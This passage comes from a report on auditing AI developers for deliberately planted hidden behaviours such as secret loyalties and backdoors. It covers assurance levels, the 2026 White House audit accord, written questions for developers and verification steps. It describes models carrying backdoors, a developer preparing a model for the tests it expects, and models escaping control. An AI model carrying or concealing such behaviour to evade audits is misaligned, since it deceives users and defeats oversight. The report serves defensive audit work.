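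| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Low, because auditors assume the company isn't deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | Good, except against extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Very good, except against evasion techniques nobody has anticipated |

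Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guess that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

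An auditor can't yet carry out the levels of audit that would catch a company determined to hide something. At the levels available now, a clean report is mainly evidence against accidents and carelessness.

The proposal also covers four kinds of risk: misuse by customers, unintended behavior, poor information security and wider social harms. A behavior the developer deliberately planted doesn't fit easily into any of them, so an auditor looking for secret loyalties would have to add that risk to the scope.

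Auditors also risk what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models, including internal versions and ones adapted for particular customers, so an audit of the public flagship may miss a riskier one. A buyer in one country should therefore ask whether the auditor tested the version sold there.

### The audits due under the White House accord

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31,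 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

The December date is for hiring the auditor. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A signed engagement letter in January will therefore provide almost no evidence about any model.

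The accord may not produce much evidence about hidden behavior later, either. The White House described the planned controls as a way to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That concerns models escaping their developers' control, whereas a developer might want a secret loyalty. DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't signed, so the accord won't help anyone assess them.

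Stan also lists Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum about possible backdoors in Claude, as a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates. A foreign buyer worried about hidden behavior that serves the American government should check whether the auditor was free to look for it, since the government helped set the program's terms.

Each company will also choose and presumably pay its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, and proposes an accreditation body. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a good question, although Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting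 Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### What to ask the developer

An auditor should put the same questions to every developer, in writing, and have an executive with authority over training sign the answers:

1. Has anyone at the company ever deliberately given this model, or an earlier version, a behavior that you have not disclosed to its users?
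2. Which subjects did you train or instruct the model to refuse or slant, and which of those restrictions did a law or an official require?
3. Who can change the training data, the weights, the system prompt or the filters without a second person's approval?
4. Which versions of the model exist, and who uses each one?
5. Has any government asked you to change a model's behavior, so far as you may lawfully say?

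The first question also covers the past because a narrow denial can be true but misleading, as Yahoo's may have been. The second lets the auditor separate compliance that the law requires from compliance that goes beyond it, which should change the estimate much more.

A refusal to answer also matters. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need usually qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which is milder than drawing an adverse inference. The milder response seems better for the fifth question, because a secrecy order may prevent an honest company from answering. The third question helps here because a company can explain who is able to alter a model without revealing whether anyone has demanded it.

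### What to verify and when to test harder

The auditor should first confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. For downloaded weights, comparing the files is enough. For an online service, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures that can show whether the audited and deployed models match. The auditor should then rerun a sample of the developer's evaluations, compare the developer's records of prompt changes with the prompts in use, and choose which training data to inspect instead of accepting the developer's selection.

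A refusal that the law requires shouldn't by itself lead to more testing. It does give the auditor topics to include in the tests, since R1's insecure code suggests that political training may affect unrelated work. If a company voluntarily goes beyond what the law requires, that is a reason to test more customers, languages and countries. Undisclosed slanting or a record of deceiving users justifies even closer scrutiny, including access to training data, because such a company might prepare its model for the tests it expects.

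An auditor should test a developer's models repeatedly if the developer has strong legal exposure, even if its record is excellent. An online model can change after the audit, so the auditor should test each update or recommend that the customer run a fixed copy on its own computers. A model that will write code for a power grid also needs more testing than one that drafts advertisements, whoever made it.

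### What the evidence lets an auditor write

In their sample conclusion for AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues give the length of the evaluation, the type of access and the ability tested, then say that the auditors found no evidence of that ability. An auditor looking for hidden behavior can follow the same pattern: "In three weeks of testing through the public interface, we found no difference in code security between the 40 customer descriptions we tried." Those tests wouldn't justify claiming that the model has no backdoors or that its developer is trustworthy.

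An auditor who has samples of training data and logs can add that the sampled records contained no examples designed to produce the behavior. The report should state who chose the sample, what the developer withheld or redacted, and who paid for the audit. It should also state when its findings expire, such as at the next change to the weights or the system prompt.

An auditor who finds a problem also needs to word the report carefully. If a model writes weaker code for one group, the auditor can report the size of the difference, the number of trials and whether another team has reproduced the result. The auditor should use the words "planted" or "sabotage" only with evidence of intent from the training data or internal records.

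The auditor should report the estimate of willingness, the test results and the legal exposure separately. A reader who disagrees with the auditor about Chinese law can then replace only the estimate of legal exposure. If the auditor combines all three into a single rating of "high risk", the reader can't tell whether the problem is the model, the company or the country.
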